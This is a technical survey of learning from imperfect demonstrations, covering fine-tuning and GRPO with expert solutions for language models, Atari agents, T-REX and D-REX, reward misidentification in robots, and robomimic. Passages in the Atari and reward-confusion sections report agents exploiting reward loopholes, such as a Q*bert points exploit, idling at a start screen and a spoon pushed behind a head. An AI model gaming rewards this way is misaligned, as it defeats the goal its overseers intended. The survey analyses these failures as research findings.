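*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a feedback loop. Text that is already likely under the model gets most of the training, becomes likelier and then gets even more, while the model drifts from its starting point. The paper adds a KL penalty to DFT for moving away from the original model, with $\beta$ at 0.05. Llama 2 7B was trained on 10,000 medical exam questions and tested on three medical benchmarks. Its average went from 31.4 to 33.4 with SFT, 29.2 with DFT and 42.0 with DFT plus the penalty. With 100,000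 questions, DFT beat SFT by 38.1 to 35.7, so more data can partly overcome DFT's resistance to new facts. In mathematics, the penalty helped with 10,000 and 100,000 examples, but DFT alone was half a point better with 30,000.

DFT can fail in mathematics too. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, applied it to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and the model's scores fell on five of six tests. SFT also lowered five of the six, though usually by less. Their method, group fine-tuning (GFT), reduces the training update only for tokens below a probability threshold and trains the others as SFT does. It also scores several answers to each problem against one another. On the MATH test, comparing answers helped more than the threshold did. SFT took Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B to 60.7, the threshold alone took it to 63.9, comparing answers alone to 66.0, and both together to 70.5.

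### Correct answers that nobody demonstrated

Comparing answers helps when a demonstration is flawless but not uniquely best, a problem that no reweighting can fix. For example, someone adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can form 50 pairs that each sum to 101, or put 100 into the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Both methods give 5,050. If the demonstration uses pairs, SFT's implied reward for a solution with the formula is 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

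*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what a learner can achieve when every demonstration is correct but other answers may be correct too. The learner never sees a reward, but it is given a list of candidate rules for which answers are correct, one of which is true. Joshi and colleagues prove that choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely, as SFT does, can fail in this setting no matter how many demonstrations there are.

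Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, and there are two candidate rules for which ones are correct. The true rule accepts 11 answers and the false rule accepts 10. Only one answer satisfies both rules, and the demonstrator always gives it. The learner must choose between two policies, each of which picks uniformly from the answers that one rule accepts. The true rule's policy gives the demonstrated answer with probability 1/11, and the false rule's policy gives it with probability 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule's policy, which is right only 10% of the time. A learner that always gave the demonstrated answer would be right under either rule.

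A real language model has more than two policies available and could copy the shared answer, but that doesn't determine how it answers new questions. In another of the paper's examples, a fully flexible policy fits every demonstration and can still get almost all new questions wrong.

The paper's alternative gives each rule an equal weight at the start and then repeats these steps:

1. Give the answer for which the rules that accept it have the largest total weight.
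2. Look at the demonstration and discard every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

Although the learner never finds out whether its answers were right, it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes with $N$ candidate rules, which is 19 for a million rules. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, but the total weight never grows, because the learner always picks the answer whose supporting rules have the most combined weight.

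Discarding rules is safe only with a perfect demonstrator. Otherwise one slip can eliminate the true rule, as it does in reward inference with an infinite rationality coefficient. For imperfect demonstrators, the learner adjusts the weights gradually, by an amount that depends on a step size $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Regret here means the total reward lost compared with always giving the best answer, and the paper proves that

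$$\text{regret of learner} \le (1 + 2\gamma) \times \text{regret of demonstrator} + \frac{\log_2 N}{\gamma}.$$

If there are a million rules, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the demonstrator loses 500 points over 10,000 questions, the learner loses at most about 800. This guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but not that it will do better. The method also needs a separate weight for every rule, which is impossible when the rules are all the reward functions a large neural network could represent.

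### Adding an expert to the group

A checker can recognise a correct answer that nobody demonstrated. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses one to compare a model's attempts at the same problem. The model writes, say, eight solutions, the checker gives each a reward $R_k$ of 1 or 0, and each solution gets an advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing. This happens most often on hard problems, where the model has the most to learn.

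Adding an expert solution to the group solves this. LUFFY, a 2025 method that later papers use as a baseline, adds a stronger model's solutions to the attempts of the model being trained. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the same and adds an SFT term for the expert solutions.

The expert's advantage is larger when the model does worse by itself, so the model imitates the expert most on problems it cannot yet solve. Suppose one of the eight solutions comes from the expert and seven from the model. If the expert's is the only one with a reward of 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so its advantage is 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65. If four of the model's attempts also succeed, the mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is 0.484 and the expert's advantage falls to 0.77.

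Now suppose the expert solution is wrong. Without a check it still gets a reward of 1.

| Model's own correct attempts, out of 7 | Expert's advantage with a reward of 1, deserved or not | Advantage of a wrong expert solution after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.77 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 |

If expert solutions are rewarded without being checked, a wrong one does the most harm on problems the model cannot solve, because no correct attempt is rewarded alongside it. It does no harm when all seven of the model's own attempts are right, because every solution in the group then gets the same reward. With a checker, a wrong expert solution has no effect on problems the model cannot solve, and when at least one of the model's attempts is right, training makes the wrong solution less likely.

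Expert solutions to hard problems can be wrong most of the time. In *MAG*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt 407 training tasks on copies of real websites, twice each, to collect expert solutions for a smaller model. The checker passed 234 of the 814 runs. Rewarding every run would have trained the smaller model on 580 failed runs, 71% of the total.

A checker that tests only the final answer will pass a solution that reaches the right number through a false step. It also needs an independent answer key. If the key came from a mistaken expert solution, the checker would pass that solution and fail every correct attempt. Fu and colleagues avoided this by using expert solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and taking the answer keys from an existing collection of problems. They also removed solutions whose answers a program could not verify. This filter matters because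 their SFT term trains the model to copy an expert solution regardless of its reward.

### What the expert solutions added

Fu and colleagues used 46,000 problems to train Qwen2.5-Math 7B and averaged its scores on five maths tests.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5 |
| GRPO, own attempts only | 49.3 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 54.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 54.5 |
| LUFFY | 55.5 |
| SRFT | 59.5 |

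The paper's abstract gives 59.1 for SRFT, and an earlier comparison in the same paper gives 47.3 for SFT, so differences of a few points between methods may reflect the set-up. The order of training also mattered in that comparison. GRPO followed by SFT scored 37.4, while GRPO alone scored 49.4. DeepSeek-R1 is far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model, so a weak demonstrator can't explain this fall. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the abrupt shift from the model's own way of solving problems to the demonstrator's.

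Another way to soften that shift is to have the model restate the expert solution in its own words. *RePO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the solution, asks for a rewrite, and scores the result. The rewrite replaces the model's worst attempt only if enough of the model's own attempts have failed. If the expert was wrong and the rewrite keeps the mistake, the checker gives it 0, so the mistake does no harm.

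Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on 18,000 hard problems. Training with RePO raised the model's MATH-500 score from 43.6 to 78.2, while training with LUFFY lowered it to 0. Fu and colleagues got good results with LUFFY on the same model, so the 0 probably reflects a training run that broke down rather than LUFFY's usual performance.

The RePO finance experiment is more informative about demonstrations because it shows that training on correct solutions in one subject can greatly reduce a model's performance in another. The training data came from 10,000 DeepSeek solutions to finance problems, filtered to keep only the correct ones. SFT on these raised Qwen3 8B from 30.0 to 39.5 on one finance test, but lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 75.1 to 41.7. With RePO, the model scored 68.1 on the finance test, and its AIME score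 fell only to 69.2.

On the website tasks, the model improved with reinforcement learning only when expert solutions were included. Gan, Wei and colleagues first trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on successful demonstrations. Its success rate on test tasks went from 8.0% to 6.9%, a drop from 14 tasks to 12 that may be due to chance. Ten attempts at GRPO without expert solutions produced no lasting gain. The team then added up to two verified GPT-5.5 runs to each group, alongside six of the model's own, and success rose from 6.9% to 13.2% (95% interval for the gain: 1.1 to 11.5 points). The model made this gain when it chose among numbered items on the screen. When it had to give pixel coordinates, success rose only from 7.5% to 8.0%.

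### When more expert data stops helping

Too many supplied solutions can leave a group with no differences in reward to learn from. Gan, Pan and colleagues varied how many of the eight answers in a GFT group came from the dataset or a stronger model. The model's average score on three tests was 30.8 with none, 45.6 with two, 43.6 with six and 24.8 with all eight. The advantage formula predicts the drop at eight, because eight correct solutions all have an advantage of 0.

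In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared mixing expert solutions into reinforcement learning with training on them beforehand. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and fitted curves to estimate where reinforcement learning would level off with unlimited computation. The estimated limit was 72.7 for LUFFY, which mixes in expert solutions, and 74.3 for reinforcement learning without them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert solutions reached 76.9, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 78.1.

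The comparison is uneven because SFT used 889,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, while the mixed methods used 37,000 problems. However, the mixed methods had done worse in preliminary runs on the full set. The starting model also matters, since LUFFY learned quickly when the team started from the maths version of Qwen. The results therefore do not contradict those of Fu and colleagues, who found that mixing worked better with 46,000 solutions and the same maths model.

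When a model can hardly solve any of the problems, nearly all the improvement comes from expert solutions. Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.1 before training, 3.0 after reinforcement learning alone and 8.5 with LUFFY. SFT on the full set raised its score to 67.7, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 70.4.

More SFT helps later reinforcement learning only up to a point. On the 889,000 solutions, switching to reinforcement learning early, with an improved version of the algorithm, gave Qwen an estimated limit of 80.7. Switching after the loss on held-out solutions had stopped falling gave 84.0. On a smaller set of easy problems, the team continued SFT until that loss had risen by more than 10% from its lowest point, and the estimated limit dropped sharply. A developer can detect this rise in loss without running any reinforcement learning.

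### Human experts and tasks without a checker

The experts in these experiments are mostly stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.5. Ding and colleagues note that they did not test human-written solutions. Rewards and advantages are calculated the same way whoever wrote the solution, and a checker can test a person's final answer just as well, but the gains may not carry over. People often skip steps that a reasoning model would write out, so the model being trained may assign their solutions a lower probability, and it could learn little from them under methods that discount unlikely text. Rewriting the solutions might help more in that case, provided the model can fill in the missing steps.

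Many tasks have no checker. A program can check the date in the Eiffel Tower paragraph, but it cannot reliably judge whether the explanation is clear. For these tasks, developers either use raters or a judge model, or give every demonstration the same reward, as some methods for game-playing agents do.

An unchecked reward of 1 is more dangerous with graded scores than with a pass-or-fail check. Suppose all seven of the model's own answers to the Eiffel Tower prompt are good and a judge scores each 0.9. The 1887 paragraph, with an automatic 1, is only a tenth of a point ahead, but its advantage is again 2.65 because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If the judge scored the paragraph too and gave it 0.62, its advantage would be −2.65. The model's answers would rarely all score the same, so the real figures would be less extreme. Gan, Wei and colleagues leave out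 the division in their web experiments. Without it, the paragraph's advantage would be 0.09 with the automatic 1 and about −0.25 with the judge's 0.62.

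## Video-game agents trained on imperfect players

Games have scores, so they are useful for studying flawed demonstrations. Researchers can hide the score from an agent during training, then use it to measure exactly how well the demonstrator and the agent play. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups did this with old Atari games and simulated robots. Their agents are long outdated, but the training rules were much like those that unified fine-tuning and self-play fine-tuning later applied to language models. The groups also found ways to train agents on demonstrations from clearly bad players.

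Most of these methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ (such as a joystick move) in state $s$ (usually the last few frames on the screen). The value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step into the future. The agent mostly chooses the action with the highest value.

### Three ways to favour the demonstrator

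Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, give the agent a reward of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step of its own. Training draws equal numbers of both kinds of step and reduces the squared error

$$\left(Q(s,a) - \Big(r + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big)\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the 1 or 0 and $s'$ is the next state. The value of a step thus approaches its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A step of the agent's own earns nothing directly, but it gains value if it leads back to a situation from the demonstrations.

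Behavioural cloning gives an agent no incentive to return to the demonstrated states, so an agent that drifts off course may never recover. Reddy and colleagues tested cloning and SQIL on a car-racing game, using demonstrations from an expert agent. When the car started facing along the road, as in the demonstrations, cloning averaged 698 points, and SQIL and the expert both averaged 704. When it started at right angles to the road, cloning averaged −45, SQIL 375 and the expert 480.

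SQIL rewards every demonstrated step equally, however good or bad it is. If the demonstrator takes a bend too wide, every step of that wide line earns 1, while a faster line earns 0. Once the agent copies the demonstrator exactly, its own copies of those steps also earn 0, so the average reward across the demonstrated and copied steps falls to 0.5. An improvement would still earn less, and nothing in the training pushes the agent to outperform the demonstrator.

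Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, gave their agent the real game score as well as human demonstrations. Their method, DQfD, adds a margin loss at each demonstrated step:

$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a positive margin for any other. The loss reaches zero only when the agent's estimated value for the demonstrated action exceeds its estimate for every alternative by at least the margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and the agent correctly estimates that the demonstrated action is worth 5 and another action is worth 7. The loss is 7 + 1 − 5 = 3, and the agent can reduce it to zero only by ranking the worse action above the better one.

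The margin loss is still useful because it holds down the network's estimates for the many actions that demonstrations leave untried. Without it, those estimates would be arbitrary. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in each state to update the states before it, so one large overestimate can spread through the whole network.

DQfD outscored the same algorithm without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games over the first million steps. The version without them needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) warn in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* that the margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. The loss did not prevent improvement in those 14 games, probably because it applies only in states from the demonstrations and a better player soon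 reaches other states.

*Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a later, stricter version of the loss, which lowers the value of every action valued too close to the demonstrated one, instead of only the highest-valued of them. This version did considerably better than DQfD on many simulated block-building tasks, which have many possible actions and rare rewards.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) create preference labels by assuming that the demonstrations are better than the agent's early play. They pair a clip of that play with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically label the demonstration as better. Self-play fine-tuning uses the same rule but keeps adding new answers as the model improves, whereas the agent's clips here all come from the start of training.

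### Nine games without a score

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks where nobody can write down a reward, so they hid the game score. An expert game tester supplied three to nine demonstrations per game, roughly 12 to 84 minutes of play. The agent first learned to imitate these using DQfD's margin loss, then trained on a reward model fitted to preferences between pairs of 1.7-second clips.

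The full schedule used 6,800 preference labels, 500 of them collected at the start. Labeling them all would take about nine hours at the team's estimate of 750 labels an hour. Other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. In most experiments, a program supplied the labels by comparing the true scores of the two clips. The automatic labels contributed up to 1,000 more pairs.

The reward model allows for mistakes by assuming that one label in ten is random. A label that contradicts the learned reward can therefore add at most $\log 20$, or about 3, to the loss, so a single mistake cannot rule out the true reward.

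The table gives scores after 50 million steps. Agents in the third and fourth score columns trained with 6,800 labels, and those in the last column trained with DQfD on the real score. Ibarz and colleagues did not list scores without demonstrations for three of the games.

| Game | Tester's average | Tester's best | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Preferences only | Demonstrations and real score |
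|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 3,000 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 100 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 5,800 | 21,800 |
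| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 1,000 | 12,400 |

Without access to the score, the agents clearly beat the tester in Pong and Enduro. They also slightly beat the tester's best Breakout game, but Breakout results varied a lot between runs. In the other six games the tester played far better than the agents, so it was reasonable to treat the demonstrations as superior. The demonstrations helped the agents greatly in four of those games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert). Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed agents trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

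In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations lowered the agent's score from 1,600 to 1,200, and extra preference labels raised its score only when it had no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues blame the tester's relatively poor driving. When they phased out the margin loss, the Enduro score rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell.

A poor demonstrator does not always hold the agent back. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points, yet the agent won by 19 with or without the demonstrations. The agent needed very few of the program's labels for Pong, so the preferences probably outweighed the poor demonstrations.

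Automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, made little difference in most games, and hurt performance in Breakout. A strong Breakout player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounces the ball around behind it, which the tester never did. The labels may still have been mostly correct, because they compared the tester with an agent that had barely begun to learn. But the reward model probably learned from them to give higher rewards to screens like the tester's, none of which showed a ball behind the wall.

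Private Eye shows the opposite effect. Adding ordinary preferences to the demonstrations badly hurt performance unless the automatic labels were included too. Points are so rare in this game that many pairs of clips contain none, and the program had to rate those clips as equal. The automatic labels still ranked the tester's clip higher, which was usually a safe assumption in this game.

Human labels also introduced errors. The agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong when contractors supplied the labels instead of a program. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could do well by their standards and still lose points.

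### Dropping imitation where the agent does better

Phasing out the margin loss weakens the influence of good and bad moves alike. Nair and colleagues' Q-filter instead decides at each demonstrated step whether to imitate. Their agent has two networks, a policy $\pi(s)$ that chooses the action and a critic that estimates its value. The imitation loss is

$$L_{\text{BC}} = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \; \mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\big],$$

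where $a_i$ is the demonstrator's action in state $s_i$. The last factor is 1 if the critic values that action above the agent's own and 0 otherwise. If the demonstrated action is worth 5 and the agent's choice is worth 7, the filter drops the example, whereas the margin loss would have pushed the agent towards the worse action. If the agent's choice is worth only 3, the agent still learns from the demonstrator.

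Nair and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. In one task the arm had to slide a puck to a target out of its reach, and only seven of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The failures were still useful because the team also treated the puck's final position as if it had been the target, so a slide that missed still showed how to reach the spot where the puck stopped.

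The full method learned to push a block about four times as fast as the same algorithm without demonstrations, and to slide the puck about twice as fast. It also learned to pick up a block and hold it at a target in the air, which the algorithm could not do without demonstrations. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

The filter works only if the critic's estimates are accurate, and early in training they often aren't. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared a similar filter with gradually reducing the weight on imitation, and the filter did worse in every test. The paper suggests that the critic's early mistakes weakened the guidance, or that the switch between imitating and not imitating was too abrupt. *SCAPE* (2021) also warns that this switching can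 make training oscillate.

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance to the filter, so that the agent stops imitating only when its own action looks clearly better. With a tolerance of 10%, an agent whose own action is valued at 7 would still imitate a demonstrated action valued at 6.5, but not one valued at 5. This keeps small errors by the critic from ruling out good demonstrations, but it also means the agent copies some slightly worse moves.

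All these filters evaluate individual moves, whereas some robot-learning methods weight whole demonstrators by skill. The filters also need a real reward to train the critic. Without one, the agent has to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do.

### Ranking poor demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, infer the goal from differences between demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, assumes that some demonstrations are better than others, but not that any of them is good. It has four steps:

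1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Cut many short snippets from pairs of demonstrations, and label the snippet from the higher-ranked one as better.
3. Train a network to give each screen a reward, so that the better snippet has the higher total.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model. If $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that snippet $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the loss is

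$$L = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \sigma\left(\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s)\right).$$

Suppose a robot should walk as far as it can, and two demonstrations cover 10 and 20 metres. Imitating both produces an average of about 15 metres, and imitating only the better one produces 20 at most. Inverse reinforcement learning does even worse if it treats both runs as perfect. Each run must then have at least as much reward as the other, so their rewards must be equal and the inferred reward cannot depend on distance.

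Ranking the 20-metre run above the 10-metre run rules that out. A reward that rises with distance fits the ranking, and an agent that maximises it will try for 30 metres, then 40. But another reward function fits just as well:

| Reward for walking $d$ metres | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with distance: $0.3d$ | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Peaks at the best demonstration: $-0.3\lvert d - 20\rvert$ | −3 | 0 | −3 |

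Both functions score the longer run 3 points higher, so both give the observed ranking a probability of 95%. More rankings of runs between 10 and 20 metres would not distinguish between them either. T-REX therefore depends on the network continuing the trend beyond its data, which is likely if it has learned a simple rule such as "further is better", but never certain.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent, and the best one covered 12.5 units of distance. T-REX reached 46.9, while an imitation method reached 7.7. The demonstrations showed the robot crawling, and T-REX learned to crawl faster rather than run. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199 units, so the style of the demonstrations still limited what T-REX learned.

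For each Atari game, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. It received only the ranking, not the scores. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 pairwise comparisons.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
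| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. But each result is the best of three training runs, and a real user would not have the true score needed to pick the best run. The demonstrations were also far worse than those Ibarz and colleagues used. In Enduro, T-REX scored 587 points, seven times the score of its best demonstration but below the human tester's average of 641.

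T-REX also worked with some human demonstrations. Trained on games by novice players, it scored 6,869 in Q*bert, where the best novice game reached 875, and it also beat the novices in Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, both games require navigating a maze while balancing several goals.

T-REX can work with imperfect rankings. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to rank videos of the agents' demonstrations, and the rankings matched the true scores for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the rankings were least accurate, its score fell from 587 to almost zero.

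The team also ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. This usually worked about as well as the true ranking. Shaikh and colleagues later made the same assumption about successive versions of a language model.

### Making a ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. D-REX clones the demonstrator, then deliberately worsens the clone's play by adding random actions. For Atari, the clone played 20 runs at each of five noise levels, with the chance of a random action ranging from 2% to 100%. D-REX ranks the runs with less noise higher and passes the ranking to T-REX.

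If the clone walks 20 metres without noise and 10 metres when half its actions are random, the method produces the ranking in the earlier example. It needs only a clone that plays better than chance. If the clone chooses the right action 80% of the time and random actions are nearly always wrong, the share of wrong actions rises from 20% without noise to 60% when half the actions are random and nearly 100% when all of them are.

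Adding noise does not reveal a mistake that the demonstrator makes consistently. Suppose a player always stops to collect a worthless object. The clone also stops, but less often as its actions become more random. D-REX ranks less noisy play higher, so it may learn to reward stopping. A person ranking real demonstrations could correct this if some of the demonstrations avoided the mistake.

Brown and colleagues give a condition under which an agent is certain to beat the demonstrator's average. Let $J$ be the expected total of the discounted true reward. The condition is

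$$J(\pi^*) - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from that of $\pi^*$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01 per step, the last term is 2. If each step can earn at most 1 point, the highest possible total is 100, so the demonstrator must be more than 2 points below the best policy even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for error, and a perfect one leaves none. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, but it does explain why beating a demonstrator is easier when the demonstrator is bad.

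The table compares D-REX with the best of its demonstrations, which again came from partly trained agents, and with an agent whose only reward was 1 point for every step it stayed in the game.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
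| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in two simulated robot tasks and in every game except Pong. In Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so its score there is weak evidence of whether it learned the demonstrator's aim.

The last column shows that some of the demonstrations were easy to beat. An agent that learned nothing from them and only tried to keep playing outscored the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Its scores would also have beaten T-REX's weaker demonstrations in five of eight games, though only barely in Pong and Space Invaders. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that both methods learned something about the goal, because an agent can last indefinitely in those games without scoring.

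The team also had to add their own knowledge, in the form of extra examples of doing nothing, ranked last. Without these examples, the learned reward function often gave agents a small reward just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it.

In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) reverse SQIL's rule. They take 50,000 steps from an agent that acts at random, label every step with a reward of 0, and train a reward model on them before collecting any feedback. In nine simulated robot tasks, this roughly matched or improved on existing methods. With as few as 60 ratings from a simulated teacher, some of the agents did about as well as one trained on the true reward. A label of 0 is usually close to correct because random actions rarely earn much reward in these tasks, and reliably bad data are easier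 to find than perfect demonstrations.

### When the learned reward points the wrong way

A trend that holds among the demonstrations may not hold beyond them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In one task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training runs, the robot approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon backwards, towards the face and beyond it, instead of reducing the distance to the mouth.

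Let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. While the spoon is in front, the rewards $-|d|$ and $-d$ rank positions identically. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the first gives −20 but the second gives +20, which is higher than the reward of 0 for reaching the mouth. The robot in the experiment moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The rankings look the same for the feeding robot as for the walking robot, although only the walking robot should continue the trend beyond its data.

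Tien and colleagues made their training runs by adding noise to an expert agent, much as D-REX adds noise to a clone, but labelled the pairs using the true reward. Even with 52,326 correct labels per task, the results were poor.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
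| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward model's high accuracy on test pairs did not help, because those pairs came from the same kinds of runs as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning then found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that no run had shown. The learned reward gave the feeding robot's bad policy 277 points and the good one 124, so the fault was in the reward rather than the search. Noisy labels made the problem worse. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse robot than another with 98.5%.

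*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this with a failure in the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. These agents received the true reward throughout training, so a correct reward does not prevent the problem if all the training examples share the same coincidence.

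Ibarz and colleagues saw similar failures when they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. They found no lasting failures of this kind when labelling continued during training, because annotators could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it. T-REX and D-REX collect no labels after training begins, which reduces the labelling work but leaves nobody to notice such loopholes.

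When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the training data, the agent exploited the penalty as well and did even worse. Collecting new comparisons addresses the cause more directly. If someone watches the feeding robot and labels a spoon at the mouth as better than one behind the head, that label contradicts the reward $-d$ but fits $-|d|$. For the walking robot, a label that prefers 30 metres to 20 would likewise rule out the reward that peaks at the best demonstration.

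## Robot demonstrations from operators of unequal skill

Large robot datasets often combine recordings from several people, and ordinary behavioural cloning copies all of them equally. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with a set of tests called robomimic. Six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video feed. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, one experienced operator recorded 200 per task.

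In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. In Square, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod, which takes more precision. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) points out that all 300 of the group's demonstrations of each task succeeded. Some operators took much longer than others, though. On Square, the experienced pair averaged 185 time steps, the adequate pair 265 and the inexperienced pair 357.

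The table gives the success rates of the trained policies in per cent. "Cloning" bases each movement on the current situation alone, while "with memory" also uses the immediately preceding steps.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Can, cloning | Can, with memory | Square, cloning | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 100 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Adequate | 100 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
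| Experienced | 100 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Inexperienced and adequate | 200 | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 76.0 | 100 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Adequate and experienced | 200 | 90.7 | 100 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All six | 300 | 86.0 | 100 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 95.3 | 100 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

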